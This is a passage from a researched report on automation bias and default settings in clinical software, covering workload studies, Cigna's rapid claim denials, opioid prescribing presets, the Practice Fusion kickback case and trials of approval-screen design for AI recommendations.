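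In a 2018 analysis, Lyell and colleagues also tested whether people rely more on the software when their cognitive load is high. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* reports that, contrary to this idea, the students who missed dangerous prescriptions had experienced lower cognitive load than those who caught them. The students had found the long cases more demanding than the short ones, so the researchers had succeeded in varying the load.

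One explanation is that checking is hard work, and the students who found the task easy weren't checking. If so, a clinic should be careful when interpreting staff surveys. If doctors say that the approval queue has become less tiring since the software arrived, the software may have made their work easier, or they may have stopped looking things up.

### Busy and tired doctors in working clinics

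Clinic records don't involve an artificial countdown, but they rarely show whether the advice was right. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covers 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the software showed them about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a patient was due a vaccine) and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

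Clinicians' workload made no measurable difference to how often they accepted reminders. Those with more visits a year than the median accepted 21.8% of reminders, and those with fewer accepted 20.6%. But clinicians who received more than about three reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, while the others accepted 26.7%. After adjusting for other differences between the clinicians, Ancker and colleagues estimated that each additional reminder per visit made a clinician 30% less likely to accept one. The likelihood of acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year rose by five percentage points.

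However, the lack of an effect is very weak evidence about short-staffed clinics, because visits per year is a poor measure of how rushed a clinician is. A clinician who works two days a week and sees a patient every ten minutes may have fewer visits a year than a full-time colleague who gives each patient half an hour. The median was 1,357 visits a year, or about 27 a week, so many of these clinicians were probably part-time. Ancker and colleagues also averaged each clinician's responses, so they couldn't compare the same doctor on a quiet day and a frantic one.

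The drug warnings are even less informative, because the clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so a heavier workload could hardly have lowered the rate. Time pressure may still have contributed to their alert fatigue, as hospital staff suggested in interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*.

A heavy workload could also either raise or lower acceptance. If it pushes doctors towards whatever is quickest, they should accept fewer reminders and more orders that are already filled in. Ancker's finding about the number of reminders fits this idea, but it doesn't show that busy doctors become more sceptical of software in general, or that they would reject more orders drafted by AI.

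Another way to look for tiredness is to compare prescribing at different hours. Suppose a practice finds that its doctors prescribe antibiotics for 30% of coughs and colds at 9 a.m. and 40% at 5 p.m. Writing the prescription can be quicker than explaining why the patient doesn't need one, so the rise could mean tired doctors take the easier course. The patients may differ too, since someone who comes after work may have waited longer and be sicker. The practice could run the same comparison for opioids, where refusing often means a long and unpleasant conversation.

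Even if the practice ruled out differences between patients, it would have learned only about decisions that the doctors made without a recommendation. A doctor who gives in to a patient's request at five o'clock might not give in to software. Approval rates by hour would be more relevant, but a rise during the day would be as ambiguous as any other approval rate.

### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

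The clearest example of approval without review involves decisions about payment rather than treatment. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, that compares each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which the company will pay for it. When the two don't match, a company doctor has to sign the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

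Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," said one, who estimated that fifty cases took ten seconds. That would be 0.2 seconds per case, which doesn't quite match the documents, but both figures are too short for a doctor to open a file.

One of the denials concerned Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose physician had ordered a $350 vitamin D test for bone pain. The test confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test wasn't "medically necessary", and a second company doctor upheld the refusal on appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the record and found the test justified. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal, so an organisation that judges its reviewers by complaints will miss most of their mistakes.

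Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after the patient has had the service. Cigna (2023) later described the process as a way to pay clinicians faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. On another company page, it calls the press coverage "riddled with factual errors". Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

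If the documents are right, doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 denials. At four minutes each, the denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or two months' work for roughly 60 full-time doctors. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna's process required a doctor's signature, but on this account the company employed too few doctors to review what they signed, even when none were absent.

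The case is weak evidence of automation bias, because a doctor without the patient's record has nothing to check the software against, however sceptical she is. It is more useful as a warning about staffing. If a clinic's queue grows while its doctors' hours stay the same, they can end up similarly unable to check the software's recommendations without anyone having decided on it, and the signatures in the clinic's records will look the same as before.

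Cigna also set expected times for slower decisions. PNHP, a doctors' group, reposted a later ProPublica report on the company's dashboards from early 2022, which listed four minutes for a prior authorisation (a decision made before the patient gets an expensive drug or procedure) and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision. One doctor, Day, recalled colleagues writing that they couldn't do the cases in four minutes, "Not if you want to do a good job." These were still decisions about coverage, but they came before the care. Each recommendation also gets four minutes on the fully staffed day in the example above, so even that day may be too rushed for complicated cases.

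### Where the saved time goes

If the software writes the doctor's notes and fills in her routine orders, she could in principle use the time saved to check its recommendations against the blood test two screens away.

Suppose software saves the lone doctor in the example 60 minutes a day and she spends all of it on review. She then has 420 minutes for 180 recommendations, or 2 minutes 20 seconds each. If the catch rate rises evenly from 40% at two minutes to 70% at four, she would catch 45% of the wrong recommendations and approve about 5.0 of them instead of 5.4. That improvement is worthwhile, but the software would need to save her six hours a day to make up fully for her absent colleague.

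She may also spend the time on something else. Lyell's students had no queue and could have used any time the software saved them to read more. They spent 34% of their time on drug references without software, 18.2% with software that worked correctly, and 26.6% with faulty software. They seem to have treated the alerts as a partial replacement for checking, which did harm only when the alerts were wrong. A short-staffed clinic also has a waiting list, and a manager who bought the software to shorten it will be tempted to fill the time saved with more patients.

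The software can help a hurried doctor even if she checks it less. In Rosbach's study, pathologists were more accurate with AI and a 10-second limit (an average error of 12.2 points) than alone with no limit (13.6). The AI reduced their average error by 3.1 points when they were rushed and 1.8 when they weren't, although the difference between those gains could easily be due to chance. A clinic that switched off a good tool during a staff shortage because nobody had time to check it might make more errors.

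How accurate the tool has to be depends on how hurry changes both the gain from right recommendations and the loss from wrong ones. For the psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, the tool stopped being worth having when about 32% of its recommendations were wrong. If hurry doubled the loss from each wrong recommendation and changed nothing else, that threshold would fall to about 19%. If it also doubled the gain from each right one, the threshold would stay at about 32%.

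## Choosing what happens by default

A clinic that can't hire another doctor can still choose the default that applies when a hurried doctor changes nothing on the screen. Hospitals have tested defaults for opioids, generic drugs and scans for years. Most of these tests used the same default for every patient, whereas newer software drafts a different order for each one.

### Why doctors keep a preset

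Keeping a preset usually takes less work than changing it. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* describes a redesigned screen on which a new opioid prescription for three days or less, as US guidance recommended, took 9 keystrokes and a longer one took 24. At an academic practice, the share of prescriptions that followed the guidance rose from 12% to 31%. The redesign had little effect at a second site, where doctors already followed the guidance more often.

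A preset can also look like advice. In *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions*, many of those interviewed took the preset number as a sign of what was expected. One resident said, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." But whoever chose the number may have had no clinical reason for it.

Responsibility may matter too. If a patient has a bad reaction, a doctor who replaced the preset has to explain why she departed from the hospital's usual order, while one who kept it can point out that the hospital chose it. This is plausible, but a field study that changes a preset alters the effort, the apparent advice and the responsibility at once, so it can't show how much each contributes.

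Doctors may not notice that a default influences their prescribing. *Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing* reports a pilot that set the default opioid prescription to 15 pills. At one site, the share of prescriptions for exactly 15 pills rose from 15.9% to 37.2%. Most prescribers didn't know the default had changed, and said they based their decisions on the patient's clinical characteristics.

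### Orders that wait and orders that go ahead

The filled-in nitrofurantoin prescription does nothing until the doctor signs it. Other orders take effect unless someone objects. For example, a hospital may repeat a blood test every morning until a doctor cancels it. *Bundled de implementation of recurring hospital orders* (Murphy, 2024) describes a hospital where patients who stayed several days often had several such orders, which had started at admission and continued without a clear reason.

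A clinic could treat its drafted orders the same way, sending them out at six o'clock unless a doctor has stopped them. Suppose the lone doctor in the earlier example spends four minutes on each recommendation and reads only 90 of her 180. If 5% are wrong and she catches 70% of the errors she reads, as before, she approves about 1.4 of the 4.5 wrong orders in that half. If unread orders need a signature, the other 4.5 wrong orders wait, along with 85.5 correct ones. If unread orders go out automatically instead, all 4.5 wrong ones reach the pharmacy or laboratory, raising the day's total from about 1.4 wrong orders to 5.9.

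Holding the unread orders delays treatment, though. There are 19 right orders for every wrong one in the unread half, so letting them all go ahead does less harm only if a wrong order is less than 19 times as harmful as a delayed right one. A renewal for a patient with a month of tablets left can wait until tomorrow with almost no harm, so there is little reason to send it unread. The calculation is harder for a patient whose insulin runs out tonight, and a clinic might do better to put that order at the top of the queue.

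### Preset numbers of opioid tablets

In 2015, two emergency departments at the University of Pennsylvania replaced their records software. The old system made doctors enter the number of opioid tablets, while the new one listed an order for 10 tablets first and one for 20 second. Doctors could edit either order, or search a database where the preset was 28. *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities* (Delgado, Shofer and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,264 prescriptions for the departments' most common opioid from before and after the switch.

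| Tablets prescribed | Change in share of prescriptions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | −5.0 |
| 10 | +22.8 (from 20.6% to 43.3%) |
| 11 to 19 | −13.3 |
| 20 | −6.7 |
| More than 20 | +2.3 |

The share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets more than doubled, but the average number of tablets didn't change. Doctors had already been prescribing small quantities, and some who would once have given fewer than 10 now gave 10. The database preset also had an effect. Among prescriptions for more than 20 tablets, the share for exactly 28 rose from 4% to 50%. A clinic that changes one preset should therefore check for others that could also affect prescriptions.

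Effort alone doesn't easily explain these results, because the order for 20 tablets was on the same short list and still became less common. Doctors may have taken the first line as a recommendation, or picked it without reading the second. One department switched four weeks before the other, which helped Delgado and colleagues rule out a general trend, but the rest of the software changed at the same time as the preset.

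A randomised study avoids that problem. In *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns* (2020), Montoy, Coralic and colleagues randomly changed the preset number of opioid tablets in emergency departments and analysed 4,320 prescriptions by 104 clinicians. Each extra tablet in the preset added 0.19 tablets to the prescription on average. Prescriptions were smaller under the lower preset in 8 of 15 comparisons between settings. HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020) reports a smaller estimate of 0.08 tablets from an analysis that adjusted for other factors.

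Lowering the preset from 20 tablets to 10 would reduce the average prescription by about two tablets on the first estimate and about one on the second. The study is equally good evidence that presets influence doctors and that doctors often change them.

*Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* reports a larger trial, which randomised 36 clinical sites with 490 prescribers and 21,331 patients. A preset of 10 tablets raised the share of new prescriptions that were for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points, without a significant increase in patients' use of health services. But the total opioid dose prescribed over 30 days did not differ significantly between the groups. The trial may have been too small to detect a difference, or later prescriptions may have made up for the smaller first ones. A clinic could therefore overestimate a preset's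 effect if it looks only at first prescriptions.

### Generic drugs and radiotherapy scans

Generic drugs are an easier case for a preset, since a generic usually does the same job as the brand and costs less. Patel and colleagues studied 255 physicians, 204 of them in clinics that changed their software so that a search for a brand name listed only the generic versions. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, reports that compared with the unchanged clinics, generic prescribing rose by 10.5 percentage points for beta blockers (heart and blood-pressure drugs) and 4.0 points for statins (cholesterol drugs). For a group of stomach-acid drugs, the rise was 2.1 points and could have been due to chance.

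A later redesign across a whole health system raised generic prescribing in primary care above 98%, according to Delgado and colleagues. That rate would be alarming for a treatment that suits 80% of patients, but a careful doctor would choose generics about that often anyway.

A preset that replaced every brand with a generic would be right for most prescriptions, but wrong for nearly all prescriptions of ciclosporin, tacrolimus and diltiazem. Under English safety guidance, doctors should prescribe these drugs by brand, as MacKenna, Bacon and colleagues (2020) note in *Impact of Electronic Health Record Interface Design on Unsafe Prescribing*. Ciclosporin and tacrolimus suppress the immune system, and a small change in the amount absorbed can matter a great deal. For tacrolimus, the wrong version could contribute to a patient rejecting a transplanted organ.

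Penn Medicine reports that a preset order halved unnecessary daily scans during radiotherapy in a randomised trial at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Patients with advanced cancer often receive radiotherapy to relieve pain. Many were having a scan at every session to check their position, although national guidelines recommend weekly scans for these patients. The preset order left out daily scans, but doctors could change it. Skipping the scan saved about two minutes a session for patients who were often in pain.

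### Presets that encourage unsuitable orders

Listing a treatment can be enough to keep doctors using it. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England, a prescribing template offered several intravenous fluids, including a starch solution that clinicians were trying to use less. In April 2009 the hospital took starch off the template but left it available elsewhere in the system. Herbert, Bordeaux and colleagues (2013), in *Use of defaults on an electronic prescribing tool*, report that average use fell from 480 ml to 21 ml per patient a month. They had about five months of data from before the change and more than three years from after it, so a wider move away from starch could explain part of the fall.

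Leis, Frost and Bryce (2017), in *Standard admission order sets promote ordering of unnecessary investigations*, tested the same effect with a comparison group. Doctors and medical students at a teaching hospital read about a man recovering from a heart attack and completed a paper order form. They were more likely to order two blood tests he didn't need if their version of the form listed them, even though the boxes beside the tests weren't ticked in advance. However, the patient was fictional, and nobody faced any consequences for ordering too much.

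Removing a preset can reduce opioid prescribing, but it can also backfire. Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues (2018), in *By Default*, studied an emergency department that removed its preset of 20 opioid tablets. The share of patients receiving exactly 20 fell from 50% to 23%, and quantities varied more. Lord, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults*, report that opioid prescribing fell after another department removed its preset. But Delgado and colleagues cite a department where the quantity rose after it removed a preset of 15. A preset moves doctors' choices towards its own number, so removing it helps only if they would otherwise choose better.

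### The case for accepting the default

Supporters of presets point out that clinics can hardly avoid them. "Every electronic health record throughout the country already has default settings for opioids," Montoy said in UCSF's *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings*. *Pragmatic Emergency Department Intervention Reducing Default Quantity of Opioid Tablets Prescribed* reports that 42% of US emergency departments have a preset above the recommended 12 tablets. Even a blank field influences doctors, because it makes every option equally slow. On this view, someone should choose the preset deliberately, and a doctor who accepts it without much thought is doing what the clinic intended.

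The argument for a default is strongest when one option suits nearly everyone. If 99 patients in 100 should get the same order, making the doctor build it from scratch each time leaves her less time for patients who need more thought and gives her 99 chances to mistype a dose. With a default, she can still change the order for the hundredth patient. The opioid redesign with 9 and 24 keystrokes reduced total keystrokes even at the site where prescribing hardly changed.

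Presets can also reduce unequal treatment. In *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, a health system made 90 days the preset length for statin prescriptions, and the share of 90-day prescriptions rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. Hispanic patients had been less likely than non-Hispanic white patients to get the longer supply, but the gap fell from 19.9 to 6.9 percentage points. Patients with low incomes had also been less likely to get it, and that gap disappeared. Changing the drug or dose within the 90 days could waste part of the longer supply, but doctors did so about as rarely as before (2.6% and 2.8%).

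These supporters chose presets that would do little harm if wrong. According to UCSF, Montoy's team judged that prescribing too many opioids was far more dangerous than prescribing too few. A patient who runs out of tablets can call for more, while leftover opioids may stay in a bathroom cabinet for years. A clinic can also base the number on what patients use. Chua, Thorne and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, lowered a preset for young people having their tonsils out from 30 doses to 12, based on earlier patients' reports of how many they had taken.

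The argument is weaker for orders drafted by AI. A committee can look up who takes statins and decide once whether a 90-day supply suits them. When software writes a new order for each patient, the committee can't review the orders in advance, and the error rate may be high among patients with kidney disease even if it is low overall.

### Practice Fusion

Supporters also assume that whoever chooses the default wants what is best for the patient. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco maker of electronic records software, is the clearest counterexample. In 2020, it agreed to pay $145 million to resolve US criminal and civil investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

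Practice Fusion admitted using its software to influence prescribing in exchange for kickbacks from a major opioid company. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and had promised the company a good return from the extra prescriptions. The company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

The civil settlement also covered thirteen other arrangements with drug companies. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Practice Fusion let these sponsors choose the guidelines behind an alert, decide which patients would trigger it and sometimes write its text. It also alleged that the alerts didn't always reflect accepted medical standards. Practice Fusion did not admit the civil claims beyond the conduct in the criminal case. Part of the civil payment settled unrelated allegations about how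 it had certified its software.

Doctors who saw these alerts still had to write the prescriptions themselves, so accepting the advice wasn't necessarily the easiest choice. The department says that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but doesn't estimate how many they would have written anyway, so the case can't show how strongly such prompts influence prescribing. Still, a drug company thought the alerts were worth nearly $1 million, even though doctors were free to ignore them.

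That freedom offers little protection if the doctor doesn't know who wrote the advice. She might have discounted an opioid salesman's leaflet, but she had no such reason to discount an alert in her own records system. A filled-in order would hide the sponsor's influence even better, because it needn't contain an argument she could disagree with.

The agreement with prosecutors required Practice Fusion to have an independent organisation approve any sponsored decision support before using it. The company also had to publish documents about its conduct, and *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont, links to more than 400 of them. A clinic can apply a simpler version of these checks to its own software by recording who chose each preset, on what evidence, who paid for it and when someone last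 reviewed it. If the vendor won't answer those questions, the clinic has a good reason to switch the preset off.

### A rule for choosing

An honest preset can still be the wrong choice if it is unsuitable for too many patients. Suppose 1,000 women have symptoms of a bladder infection, and nitrofurantoin would be wrong for 30 of them because their kidneys work poorly. The clinic could fill in the prescription, list three antibiotics with none selected so that the doctor has to choose, or leave the order blank. The figures below are invented. The 60% and 45% come from the earlier example in which doctors saw the filled-in prescription or no recommendation.

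| What the screen shows | Extra time per patient | Share of the 30 who still get nitrofurantoin | Wrong orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin filled in | None | 60% | 18 |
| Three antibiotics, none selected | 15 seconds | 50% | 15 |
| A blank order | 60 seconds | 45% | 13.5 |

The clinic can then work out how much time it spends to prevent one wrong order:

minutes per wrong order prevented = extra minutes per patient ÷ (share of patients for whom the preset is wrong × fall in the share of those errors that get through)

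Replacing the filled-in prescription with the list takes 0.25 ÷ (0.03 × 0.10), or about 83 minutes of doctors' time for each wrong order prevented. Going from the list to a blank order adds 45 seconds per patient and prevents fewer errors, so it takes 0.75 ÷ (0.03 × 0.05), or 500 minutes, for each additional wrong order prevented.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the wrong order would do, so the clinic has to decide how much time it would give up to prevent one error of each kind. It might accept 20 minutes for a statin prescription of the wrong length, two hours for an antibiotic that won't work, and ten hours for a dangerous dose of a blood thinner. The next table applies the same assumed times and error rates to all three errors.

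| Share of patients for whom the preset is wrong | Minor harm (worth 20 minutes) | Moderate harm (worth 2 hours) | Serious harm (worth 10 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Preset | Preset | Active choice |
| 3% | Preset | Active choice | Preset nothing |
| 20% | Active choice | Preset nothing | Preset nothing |

Blank orders look better here than they should, because doctors also make mistakes when they write an order themselves. If doctors typed a wrong dose for 2 in every 1,000 of the women whom nitrofurantoin suits, then compared with the list, a blank order would cause about 1.9 new errors and prevent only 1.5, so it would be less safe as well as slower. A blank order makes most sense when the software has no good option to offer, as with the starch in Bristol, where even listing it seems to have increased its use.

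Requiring an active choice helps only if the doctor thinks about the options. If she clicks the first antibiotic on the list every time, the list prevents no errors and still takes 15 seconds. The clinic can check for this by changing the order of the options and seeing whether she still picks whichever comes first.

Each minute also matters more on a short-staffed day. A 15-second step on all 180 recommendations would take 45 of the lone doctor's 360 minutes, time she could otherwise spend looking up test results for the riskiest patients.

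A clinic can save much of that time by using different settings for different patients. Suppose software finds a recent, normal kidney result for 800 of the 1,000 women, and only 2 of the 30 unsuitable patients are among them (perhaps because their kidneys have worsened since the test). The clinic could keep the filled-in prescription for those 800 and require an active choice for the other 200. The extra step would then take 50 minutes in total instead of 250 and prevent 2.8 wrong orders instead of 3, which works out to about 18 minutes per wrong order prevented.

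## Designing the approval screen

A preset determines what one click does, but the doctor must also be able to tell when that click would be wrong. A clinic can decide whether she sees the software's advice before forming her own view, what explanation comes with it, whether a warning appears, and how much she has to do before she signs. Researchers have tested all of these choices, though mostly on diagnosis in written cases. Most of these measures also take time, and on the short-staffed day in the earlier example she has only two minutes for each recommendation.

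### Whose opinion comes first

A doctor who picks an antibiotic before the software's draft appears can compare the draft with her own choice. If she sees the draft first, she may anchor on it, which means starting from it and adjusting too little.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator, and varied when the doctors consulted it. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other group first answered using ordinary references, then pasted their answers into the AI and could revise them after reading its response. Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases.

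| | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before seeing the AI's view | Not measured | 75% |
| Average final score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

The three-point gap between the final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the trial closest to an order, the doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

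This is weaker support for showing the advice first than it looks, because the AI alone averaged 87%, so anything that made doctors follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the advice, so their trial can't show which order is safer when the advice is wrong. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%. There is no such figure for the other group, because those doctors gave no answer before seeing the advice.

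Asking the doctor first also seems to have made the AI echo her diagnoses, even though the researchers had told it to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A doctor who proposes nitrofurantoin and asks for a second opinion could therefore get her own opinion back. Software can avoid this by storing its recommendation before it receives hers and showing it afterwards.

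Writing out a full opinion is also too slow for most items in a queue. The physician could instead commit to a choice by tapping one of three antibiotics before the software shows which one it recommends. This is the active choice described earlier, with the recommendation delayed by a few seconds.

A third arrangement hides the AI from the first doctor. She decides alone, the software compares her answer with its own, and a second doctor gives an opinion only if the two answers differ. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) found this the most accurate arrangement for MRI scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%), while showing the AI's advice first did best for ECGs (82%). Some of the benefit presumably came from the second doctor rather than from hiding the AI.

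For prescriptions, the second opinion could come from a pharmacist. If the software disagreed with one order in ten, the pharmacist would review 18 of the day's 180. But the doctor would have to write all 180 herself, and she would hardly have time with the clinic's only other doctor away.

### When an explanation helps a doctor check

Many designers hope that doctors who can see the software's reasons will notice bad ones. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Some predictions came from an ordinary AI model, and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation,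 an image showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

| Advice | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points lost with the biased model, and even that could be chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations may have helped substantially or not at all. The problem was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

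Explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a visual explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

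Written reasons might work better than highlighted images, because a doctor can follow an argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Some radiologists had no AI support. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

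| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy over no AI (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step format produced a statistically significant gain. The study's data give limited support to Spitzer and colleagues' explanation that this format helped radiologists judge whether the advice was sound. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with a step-by-step argument as with a short answer. They also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the argument for it was wrong, which is hard to explain if they were checking the argument.

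Some of the gain came from more accurate advice, as GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a short answer. The format's advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for accuracy. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three versions were right or all three were wrong, but this also removed cases where the format could have mattered most.

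The 80% figure for the list is the most worrying, though it rests on only a few cases. The researchers suggest that a list of five named options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. A short list of antibiotics could have the same effect, so a clinic that uses one should put "none of these" and a search box beside the options.

An explanation is useful if it gives the doctor something she can quickly check against the record or the patient. "Kidney function last measured 14 months ago" gives her a reason to stop before approving nitrofurantoin for a bladder infection. "Nitrofurantoin is a common first choice for bladder infections" is true whatever the patient's kidney function, so it can only persuade her, and a longer version might persuade her more. Sánchez raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes AI advice seem more certain than it is, but found no study that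 had tested this directly.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations can increase trust in wrong advice. Both findings favour showing the blood test result next to the prescription over adding more explanation. In Festor's simulation, intensive-care doctors didn't go back to the chart any more than usual when the advice was unsafe, but they could see a result placed beside the order without going back.

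To test whether its explanations inform doctors or merely persuade them, a clinic can change the reasons shown with a recommendation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers kept the AI's insulin dose but replaced the reasons for it with shuffled ones. If doctors in the clinic's own test accepted doses equally often with real and shuffled reasons, the explanations would be taking up their time without helping them check the dose.

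### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

A warning takes less time to read than an explanation. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six written cases to 72 doctors with training in AI. The doctors could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished, but three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a score and a coloured light for each recommendation.

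According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models rated their confidence in each recommendation, and the average set the colour of a light on the screen. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A general safety warning remained visible even when the light was green. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which also made the recommendations, so only two were independent of the model being rated.

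Doctors who saw the accuracy figure and the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be anywhere from trivial to very large. The estimated gain is about half the 14-point drop that flawed advice caused in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial by the same group, but the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. Because the doctors saw both cues together, the trial can't show whether the figure, the lights or the combination helped.

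The light may also have performed better on the planted errors than it would in a clinic. People had put those errors into the text, so GPT-5.1 was checking mistakes it hadn't made. A model may well rate its own mistakes as sound, and other models with similar training may agree. If a severe penicillin reaction were recorded only in a scanned letter that none of the three models could read, they would all miss it and the light would be green.

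A wrong green light could be worse than no light, because a doctor may check less when she sees it. Suppose she catches 50% of wrong recommendations without a light. With one, she catches 70% of those marked red or orange, but only 20% of those marked green:

catch rate = share of errors flagged × 70% + share of errors marked green × 20%

If the light flags 90% of the errors, her catch rate rises to 65%. If it flags 60%, her catch rate stays at 50%, and if it flags only 30%, her catch rate falls to 35%. These percentages are invented, but a clinic that buys such a light needs to know the real ones. A third of Penda's green ticks had treatment errors behind them, which suggests that the concern is plausible.

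If the light turns green only when all three models have complete confidence, most recommendations may be orange. A doctor who sees 150 orange lights a day will probably stop noticing them, as doctors do with drug-interaction alerts.

A clinic could avoid part of the problem by leaving out green and showing only warnings, although a doctor may still find the absence of a warning reassuring. It could also replace the colour with a statement of what the software did and did not check, such as "Allergy list checked. Two scanned letters not read." This takes a few seconds longer to read, but it shows the doctor what still needs checking. The general accuracy figure would be more useful if it came from the clinic's own patients, because a model that does well on standard medical tests may do worse on elderly people with several diseases.

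### Making the doctor do some of the work

The screen can also make it harder to approve a recommendation without thinking. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for steps that interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist before surgery.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these steps on 199 people recruited online, who were not doctors. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers, some of them wrong. In the first version, participants had to click to see the suggestion. In the second, they answered before seeing it and could then change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

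People in the forcing groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, but they still followed some when they would have done better alone. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A manager who chooses a screen based on which one doctors like may therefore choose the one that protects patients least.

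Participants who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the forcing steps, though they presumably needed them least. Buçinca and colleagues tested laypeople on a nutrition puzzle, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much the steps would help doctors. But they also cite medical studies in which forcing steps at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about bias did.

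In a clinic, a wait before the advice appears would give the doctor time to think, but she may answer a message instead. She may also resent the wait if she learns that the software already had its answer. Having to click to see the advice takes almost no effort, but after a week she may click before looking at the patient's details.

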